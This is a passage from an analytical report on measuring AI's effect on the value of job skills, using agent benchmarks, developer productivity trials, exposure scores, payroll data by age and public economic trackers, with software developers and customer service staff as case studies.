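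Small error rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step job correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete the job correctly 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.5% of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers whether METR's results fit this pattern, with the same chance of failure in every minute of a task. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at a constant rate and had a 50% chance of completing a 59-minute task, it would have an 80% chance of completing a 19-minute task. The measured figure for 80% success was 15 minutes, which is fairly close to that prediction.

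The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. GPT-5's record on METR's tasks suggests that errors cluster, since it always failed some tasks and never failed others. Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions.

OpenAI's models also can do some tasks that they don't do reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company published success rates for the tasks its researchers actually give to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour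 tasks without help. These findings are compatible because the announcement describes the best cases, while the success rate is an average.

### From a score to a job

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and the people METR timed, whom it compares to new recruits or freelancers, had never seen the material before. On METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix a problem than the people who maintained the code, and that the AI's results matched what the contractors' times predicted. A one-hour horizon in contractor time could therefore equal only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time.

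Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons on METR's scale. The tasks that agents completed 80% of the time took people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style estimates for the same models were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. These ratios are uncertain because METR hadn't measured the models on its own tasks, so Naam inferred their horizons from an index that combines many other benchmarks.

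Some of the gap probably reflects familiarity. If Google's nine minutes are an employee's time, a contractor would need between 45 minutes and 2.7 hours for the same work, compared with the six hours that Naam's ratio implies. Impossible tasks, which Naam also discusses as an objection, could explain more of the gap. Kwa and colleagues measured mostly tasks that someone had completed, but employees sometimes give an agent a problem that has no solution. If one in ten tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with *β* equal to 1, that alone would halve the 80% horizon. Even so, OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes uneven performance, and Faisal reports that OpenAI admits its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

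Success also varies greatly within one job. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on whether a model in training was learning as it should, but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks for running finished models. A single score for "AI research" would hide this difference, even though the two skills could soon have very different prices.

Then someone has to check the result. Suppose a person spends *r* hours checking the AI's work, which is good enough with probability *p*, and otherwise does the whole job alone in *H* hours. The expected time is

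*r* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is less than *H* only if *r* is less than *pH*. Patwardhan and colleagues studied arrangements of this kind and concluded that AI with human oversight could be faster and cheaper than an unaided expert. The result depends heavily on *p*. For the Remote Labor Index's median project of 11.5 hours, with one hour of checking:

| Chance that the AI's work is acceptable | Expected hours | Change in working time |
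|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 12.2 | 6% more |
| 16.1% (best agent, July 2026) | 10.6 | 7% less |
| 50% | 6.8 | 41% less |

A freelancer loses time by using an AI that scores below about 9%. A benchmark score can therefore rise for a year without affecting work, then begin to affect it within a few months. In practice the change is probably more gradual, because a person can often fix a flawed draft faster than they can start again.

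Price is also a barrier. If every attempt by Fable 5 used its full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $930 ($150 / 0.161), more than the $600 that the average freelancer charged. The real cost is lower if many attempts end early, but this estimate leaves out the cost of checking the projects to find the one in six that is acceptable. According to Udinmwen, some OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs, which few employers would pay. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

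A benchmark that measures only robots' abilities would overstate how soon most manual skills will lose their value, because it leaves out price. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. AI software has become cheaper much faster than robots, so there is no reason to expect the same delay in office work.

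### A trial with experienced developers

AI scores best on programming, so benchmark gains should reach real work there first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on mature projects they had known for an average of five years. The study randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

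Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The result fits the comparison between contractors and maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour is based on how long tasks take people new to the code, but these developers knew their code well. They often knew the solution already, so an AI's attempt just gave them more to read and correct. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' limited experience with the tools. With 16 people, the trial can't show how AI affected programmers in general, and beginners working on unfamiliar code might well have benefited.

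These developers' wrong estimates of how much time AI saved them are just as important for this subject, because surveys that ask workers about time savings, including the Danish one that found savings of about 3%, depend on the same kind of estimate.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with more developers and newer tools. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to the results. Tasks took about 18% less time with AI among developers who had taken part before, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits they took 4% less, which could easily be chance. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers had begun to hold back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which left the tasks on which AI helped most out of the data.

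Taken at face value, the change among returning developers, from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, is large for less than a year, but small compared with the growth in time horizons, which multiplied several times over the same period. Benchmark gains did carry over to these developers' work, but late and much reduced. The developers' refusal to work without AI is also evidence that it helps them, since people don't usually turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down. However, these developers had been wrong before about whether AI slowed them down.

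Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's economists found weekly requests to the company's most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5 times between April and November 2026. The economists also linked benchmark gains to faster growth in use. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells the models, and heavier use doesn't show that the work got done faster or that anyone's skill became less valuable.

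### What a score can show about a skill's value

The market for a skill could shrink even while AI scores near zero on every benchmark that tests whole jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI do tasks that their own research group, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the standard expected of an employee. These systems could not replace a member of staff, but if AI does most of a task and a person finishes it, the group needs fewer hours from people with the skills that the AI supplied.

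A high score shows only that AI can do a certain kind of task under test conditions, so the choice of tasks matters. *GDPx* covers fields where Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. Scores were much higher when OpenAI chose occupations by their share of the economy. Neither benchmark samples the skills of the workforce evenly, so an average score on either one is weak evidence about any particular worker.

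Benchmarks can show which parts of a job AI still does badly. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of the results useful, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tests included too few of these tasks to show how fast AI is improving at them, but the results suggest that judging open-ended work kept its value in 2026 better than producing work that a computer can check.

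Cheaper production can even raise the value of that judgement. Suppose a consultancy sells 100 market reports a year. Each takes ten hours of writing at $80 an hour and two hours of checking by a senior analyst at $100 an hour, so it costs $1,000. If AI writes the report for $20 but its errors are harder to spot, checking takes three hours and the cost falls to $320. If clients then order 250 reports, the checking needed rises from 200 hours a year to 750.

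| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sold | 100 | 250 |
| Cost per report | $1,000 | $320 |
| Hours of writing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hours of checking | 200 | 750 |

The writing skill has become obsolete in this firm, while demand for checking has almost quadrupled. Even if clients ordered no more reports than before, the firm would need 300 hours of checking instead of 200. A benchmark of report writing would have predicted that the writing skill would become obsolete, but not that demand for checking would rise.

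Whether checkers' pay rises depends on how many people can do the job. If writers can learn it quickly, they will compete for 750 hours of work, down from the 1,200 the firm used to pay for in total, and pay for checking might not rise. If checking takes years of practice, the firm will bid for the few people who have that experience.

People who check others' work also benefit only while AI is bad at checking. In July 2026, the AI judges in the Remote Labor Index still accepted two to three times as many projects as human judges did. For people who judge work for a living, that ratio is probably a better warning of obsolescence than the automation rate is, and it would be worth measuring for each new model.

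## How early each measure signals, and how often it misleads

*Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that some AI developers and economists warn of large effects on jobs within one to five years. A measure can help people prepare for such a change only if it moves well before jobs and pay do and doesn't often move for other reasons.

### Four tests of a warning

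Lead time is how long before a change in jobs or pay a measure begins to move, but people can act on the figures only once they are published. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that young people in exposed jobs did not fall clearly behind other staff in the same firms until 2024. Their first payroll study came out in August 2025, eight to twenty months later. A student choosing a four-year degree needs a warning several years ahead.

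A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by a fall in pay or employment, and a missed change is a fall that came without a warning. Lowering the threshold for a warning reduces missed changes but causes more false alarms.

How often a warning is right also depends on how common large losses are. Suppose that 90 out of 1,000 occupations are about to shrink by a quarter or more in a decade, roughly the share of jobs affected from 1999 to 2018, and that a measure flags 80% of them and 20% of the others. It flags 72 + 182 = 254 occupations, and 28% of its warnings are right. If AI were about to shrink 400 occupations that much, the same measure would flag 320 + 120 = 440, and 73% of its warnings would be right. The poor record of past exposure scores therefore doesn't prove that they would fail in a period of much greater change.

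A measure should also distinguish a lost skill from a changed one. A programmer who now reviews AI-written code has a different job, but the employer may still be paying for the same knowledge of programming.

### The measures compared

Besides the four kinds of measure, the table includes the number of job advertisements and employment by age, because both have featured heavily in the debate about AI.

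| Measure | Lead time | False alarms | Missed changes | Separates lost from changed skills? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill turnover | Unclear, because technical jobs scored high long before generative AI. | Frequent, because rewritten advertisements and a new mix of employers raise the score. | Some, because employers can keep naming a skill while paying less for it. | No, because added and dropped skills count the same. |
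| Exposure judged by raters | Possibly years, but a fixed score gives no date. | Frequent, because many high-scoring occupations go on growing. | Some, because a rule that protects a job today can lower its score. | No, because a high score fits both replacement and help. |
| Observed exposure | Short so far, because the records begin in 2024. | Moderate, because people use AI for many tasks without anyone losing work. | Frequent, because one company's records leave out rival and specialised tools. | Partly, because automating use is a rough guide to replacement. |
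| Benchmarks | Months to years, because scores rise within weeks of a model's release. | Frequent, because scores leave out price, checking and demand. | Some, because AI can take over part of a job while failing at the whole. | No, because they test AI and not what employers pay for. |
| Number of advertisements | Months, because firms can stop advertising at once. | Frequent, because interest rates and hiring booms move it too. | Some, because the total can stay flat while the kinds of job change. | No, because firms may want fewer people with the same skills. |
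| Employment by age | Little, because it is itself one of the outcomes. | Moderate, because recessions also hurt beginners most. | Some, because people can keep their jobs while their skills lose value. | No, because it contains no prices. |
| Return to experience | None, because it takes two to four years of pay data. | Frequent, because hiring fewer beginners can change it without any change in salaries. | Frequent, because a loss at every career stage leaves it unchanged. | Partly, because it uses pay but not the pay for a single skill. |

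The conclusion about recessions is based on *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), which points to similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Today's kind of AI played no part in those declines.

Shen and Fang (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, found that the intensity of online discussion of language models predicted changes in job advertisements, net hiring and the length of unemployment one to seven months ahead. That much warning might help someone decide when to look for a job, but it is too little for retraining. The study also compared several methods, outcomes and time lags to find where discussion predicted best, and a search like that usually turns up some relationships by chance.

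### Software developers, 2007 to 2026

Developers appear in the data behind every measure, so their history makes it possible to compare the dates.

| Date | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | Skill turnover | Computer occupations score 4.8, against an average of 3.01 |
| 2022 | Advertisements | The number more than doubles in the boom, then falls steeply |
| 2023 | Exposure | Raters judge 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations to be within AI's reach |
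| 2023 | Benchmarks | AI scores 4.4% on software engineering problems |
| January 2024 | Employment | The US has fewer developers than six years earlier |
| 2024 | Benchmarks | The score reaches 71.7% |
| 2024 | Employment by age | Young people in exposed jobs fall behind others in the same firms |
| Winter 2024–25 | Recorded AI use | Computer and mathematical tasks make up 37% of sampled Claude conversations |
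| February 2025 | Advertisements | The number stands about 35% below February 2020 |
| Early 2025 | Benchmarks | The best model has a time horizon of 59 minutes |
| Late 2025 | AI-written code | AI generates about half of Google's new code |
| December 2025 | Pay | Advertised pay is about 2% higher than a year earlier |
| March 2026 | Recorded AI use | Programmers have an observed exposure of 75%, the highest of any occupation |
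| 2026 | AI-written code | Google's share reaches about three-quarters |
| Mid-2026 | Advertisements | The number is almost 15% above February 2025 |
| July 2026 | Employment by age | Developers aged 22 to 25 are far fewer than in late 2022, while older groups have grown |
| November 2026 | Benchmarks | The best models finish tasks that take a person about a working week |

Skill turnover did not predict the fall in jobs for beginners. It was high before both the hiring boom and the bust, and it had been higher in technical jobs since the early 1980s.

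The number of software job advertisements was the first measure to change direction. It more than doubled in 2022, which happened in no other field, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). The decline began before ChatGPT came out that November, so AI can't have caused its start. Even in 2023, models solved only 4.4% of the problems on a benchmark cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

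The most likely cause of that early fall is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributes part of the slowdown in technology hiring to firms that had hired too many people after the pandemic, CIO Dive reports. A US tax change in 2022 also stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately. All three factors had been present for more than a year by January 2024, when the country had fewer developers than in January 2018, according to ADP Research.

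These causes can explain much of what happened to developers, but less of the gap between young and older workers, which remains in the payroll study when computer occupations or technology firms are excluded. If AI's own effect on beginners began in 2024, the exposure scores came out about a year earlier. Benchmark scores jumped in 2024, and Anthropic's first records of Claude use appeared in early 2025, after the decline had begun.

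The exposure scores' one-year lead overstates their value as an early signal, because the same scores applied to experienced developers, whose numbers grew. It is also uncertain whether AI was good enough in 2024 to replace beginners. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute, cites a trial in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% faster, with the largest gains for the less experienced. But in METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers took longer with AI. Both results are consistent with AI first taking over beginners' work, though the evidence for this is thin.

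The recovery in developer job advertisements is the most surprising entry. Indeed Hiring Lab dates it from the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025, and all US advertisements have fallen by 7% since then. The recovery sped up in 2026. *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), an Indeed index republished by the St. Louis Fed on FRED, rose from 67.4 in early December 2025 to 72.1 on May 1, 2026, where February 2020 is 100. So demand for developers rose while AI's share of Google's new code went from half to three-quarters. Indeed Hiring Lab found the same reversal across occupations, with those most exposed to AI losing the most advertisements between May 2022 and May 2026 but gaining the most in the last of those years.

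Beginners may not have gained much, since senior roles account for 71% of the increase in developer advertisements in the year to May 2026. Some of the advertisements may not lead to jobs. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) matched advertisements to the same company's hires for the same role and seniority within about six months, and found that advertisements per hire have risen for six years.

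Pay had not fallen by the end of 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) describes growth in developers' advertised pay as volatile but trending upwards. If beginners' skills did lose value in 2024, pay has lagged employment by more than a year, and it may never reflect the loss if firms hire fewer people instead of cutting pay.

### Customer service staff

Customer service jobs grew quickly in the decade to 2018 and showed no sign of a decline. The warning came from exposure scores and the customer support trial. According to SIEPR, AI helped novice agents in the trial resolve 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled agents gained nothing and gave slightly worse answers.

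Higher productivity can reduce the hours firms need from novices, although better results might have made firms keener to hire them. An agent who resolves 30% more issues per hour needs only 1/1.3 = 77% of the time to handle the same number, so a call centre with the same number of calls needs 23% fewer hours from its novices. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the ADP payroll study, shows that employment has declined noticeably since ChatGPT's release among representatives aged 22 to 30 and grown in the older groups.

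The study appeared in 2023 and the decline was public by August 2025, so the lead was two years at most. The age pattern resembles that of developers, but software firms' tax bills and post-pandemic overstaffing should matter less to call centres, which makes AI a more plausible common cause. Moving call centres abroad could also have cut American jobs, but that should have hurt agents in their forties too. By July 2026, employment of home health aides, whose work AI barely touches, had grown most among under-26s, so employers had not stopped hiring young people everywhere.

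### When the measures disagree

In many office jobs, AI benchmark scores have risen sharply while employment has stayed flat. SIEPR calculates that between 2022 and 2026 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 for the least exposed fifth. Perhaps few firms use AI for the work that the benchmarks test, but surveys differ too much to settle this. About 20% of firms use AI according to the Census Bureau, over 40% of workers do according to a household survey, and over 80% of employees do according to a survey of executives.

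Firms may also use AI heavily and sell more as a result. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* cites radiologists, who are busier and better paid than ever even though AI outperforms doctors at some of their work.

Or firms may have cut jobs, but too few for a survey to detect. Meng and Chen tested this with workers' reports that generative AI saves them about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using it. If employers turned all of that into job cuts, employment would fall by 0.36% for each 1% of work time that people spend with AI. When Meng and Chen redid the Budget Lab at Yale's comparison, the data were consistent with a fall of up to 0.39%. Surveys that found no effect therefore can't rule out that employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. The margin is narrow, and the result depends on the assumption that people's time with AI is proportional to their occupation's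 observed exposure. The possible loss is small for now, because the saved time is only 1.4–2.2% of all working hours.

Records of how many hours workers in each occupation spend using AI, along with their firms' output and staffing, would distinguish between these explanations. Low AI use would suggest slow adoption, while high use with rising output would suggest growing demand. If use were high but output flat, job cuts would probably follow, unless staff were using the saved time for something the firm doesn't count as output.

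When skill turnover is high but pay is steady, workers may have learned replacements for the skill they lost, as Flash programmers did. But the same pattern can appear when employers reword their advertisements, when the dropped skill was a small part of what they paid for, or when pay scales have yet to adjust. Researchers could test these explanations by following people who had the dropped skill and comparing those who learned a replacement with those who didn't. If only those who learned nothing new fell behind in pay, the skill became obsolete and learning hid the loss. If neither group fell behind, probably only the wording changed, or pay has not caught up. Starting pay for the same post would show such a delay, since it changes before average pay.

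Since 2022, firms have employed fewer beginners and the return to experience has risen. AI may have caused both by lowering the price of textbook knowledge and raising the price of judgement. Alternatively, firms may have cut recruitment in a weak economy, which would raise the measured return if the best-paying employers cut most. Or remote work may have made beginners harder to train.

Comparisons between firms or places that adopt AI and those that don't give conflicting results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in those where use is just emerging. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) summarizes a study of American firms in which junior employment fell sharply at AI adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed.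 It also describes a newer version of the Danish study, which found a similar age pattern but no link to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI. Revelio Labs found that headcount grew 27% more at adopters (31% for senior roles and 6% for junior ones), but adopters were already growing faster before they adopted.

The useful data here would be the inflation-adjusted pay of individual experienced workers. If AI has made their judgement more valuable, their own pay should rise, most of all at firms that use AI heavily. If only the number of beginners has changed, experienced workers' pay should follow that of similar workers elsewhere. A recovery in hiring would also be informative, because beginners should return if the economy kept them out.

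### The pattern that would mark a transformative change

A gap in employment growth between exposed and other occupations does not by itself show an AI effect, since ordinary turnover also produces large gaps. In the payroll data, employment since ChatGPT's release has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed, a gap of 0.9 points. From 2013 to 2018, the gap between routine office and sales jobs and other jobs was more than twice as large. An AI effect as large as that of earlier computing would widen the current gap to about 2 points a year across all ages, and a transformative effect would have to widen it much further.

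Several measures would also have to move together:

| | Recession | Ordinary turnover | Transformative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | No lasting rise | Grows at its usual rate | Grows much faster for years |
| Who loses work | Beginners and cyclical industries | People in particular occupations | People of all ages in many occupations |
| Pay after changing jobs | Lower for a time | Often recovers elsewhere | Stays lower, because skills lose value elsewhere too |
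| Labour's share of income | Returns to about its old level | Moves slowly | Falls quickly and keeps falling |

Faster growth in output per hour combined with a falling labour share is the most informative signal, because a recession doesn't produce that combination. For skill obsolescence, the most important measure is pay after a job change. Workers whose skills were losing value have usually been able to move to other work, as engineers do when they become managers, but a transformative change would remove many of those options.

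AI could also be transformative without making workers poorer, since pay could rise while labour's share fell if output grew fast enough. If output rose by half and labour's share fell from 60% to 50%, total pay would still be 25% higher (1.5 × 50 / 60 = 1.25). A measure of relative skill prices would miss much of this change.

### Whether the public trackers would show it in time

Stanford's AI Economic Indicators include the *Canaries Dashboard* and a tracker for transformative change, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). The tracker follows 12 national series, such as productivity growth, capital's share of income and electricity generation. For each one, researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate the range of values expected if the series had stayed at its 2010 level. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of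 transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. In May 2026, seven series were neutral, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. In July, the counts were six, four and two.

By chance alone, a fifth of the series, or about 2.4 out of 12, should land at or above the mild level. The two strong results, for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets, are also not new evidence about AI, because both continue rises that began long before ChatGPT. The Stanford researchers held the simulations at the 2010 level partly so that lasting trends would count as evidence. That choice makes the tracker sensitive to slow change, but it also causes a false alarm whenever an old trend continues.

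The tracker deliberately uses direct measures of economic impact instead of leading indicators, so it is better at confirming a transformation than at warning of one. Its one-year averages also delay the signal. If productivity growth jumped from 1.5% to 4%, the average would be only 2.75% after six months. Only the real interest rate might move early, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. But real interest rates also rise when central banks fight inflation, as in 2022.

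The *Canaries Dashboard* is faster, with a lag of about a month, and covers some 730 occupations. Its weakness is its sample of 25,000 firms, which leaves out new businesses and has too many workers in exposed jobs. A reader can also mistake a general slump for an effect of AI:

| Yearly change in employment, ages 22–25 | Average since November 2022 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
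| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Employment in exposed jobs fell faster for both sexes, but employment in the least exposed jobs weakened even more. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed, from 5.8 points to 1.8 for women and from 5.2 points to 4.2 for men. Taken alone, the faster fall in exposed jobs would suggest that AI's effect was getting worse. The figures for the least exposed fifth are rough because it holds only 6% of the sample's workers.

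If AI's effects were becoming transformative, the gap should spread to older workers. Stanford already reports faint signs of this up to age 34. A gap among people in their forties outside a recession would be a much more serious warning than a further fall among beginners, and the dashboard would probably show it within months.

The Budget Lab at Yale uses a monthly household survey to track the mix of occupations and the AI exposure of unemployed people. Its researchers write in Brookings that the method might miss a small disruption but would detect a large one. That seems right for mass layoffs. If firms cut exposed jobs by 5% a year and half of those workers were still unemployed at the end of the year, the unemployment rate in exposed occupations would rise by about 2.5 points. A test that can detect a one-point gap would do so in about five months. If firms instead stopped hiring and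 young people took other jobs, the same test might never detect anything. It would also miss changes within occupations, where Revelio Labs finds most of the recent change in work activities.

Anthropic's index could give the earliest warning of the three, because it tracks how people use AI before any job changes. An important sign would be businesses handing whole tasks to AI. According to Brookings, 77% of the tasks business customers gave Claude through its programming interface in 2025 involved automation, whereas about half of chat use complemented people's work. But the index contains no data on jobs or pay, it covers only one company's customers, and changes in its methods have made its figures hard to compare over time.

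All three trackers depend on data that private companies can withdraw, or on a survey too small to follow young workers in single occupations. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that neither the public nor the federal government has detailed, real-time and impartial data on AI's effects on workers. The most useful addition would be a monthly government payroll record of each worker's occupation and pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe something close to this as the ideal. It would let researchers follow people whose old skill is no longer in demand and see what they earn in their next job.
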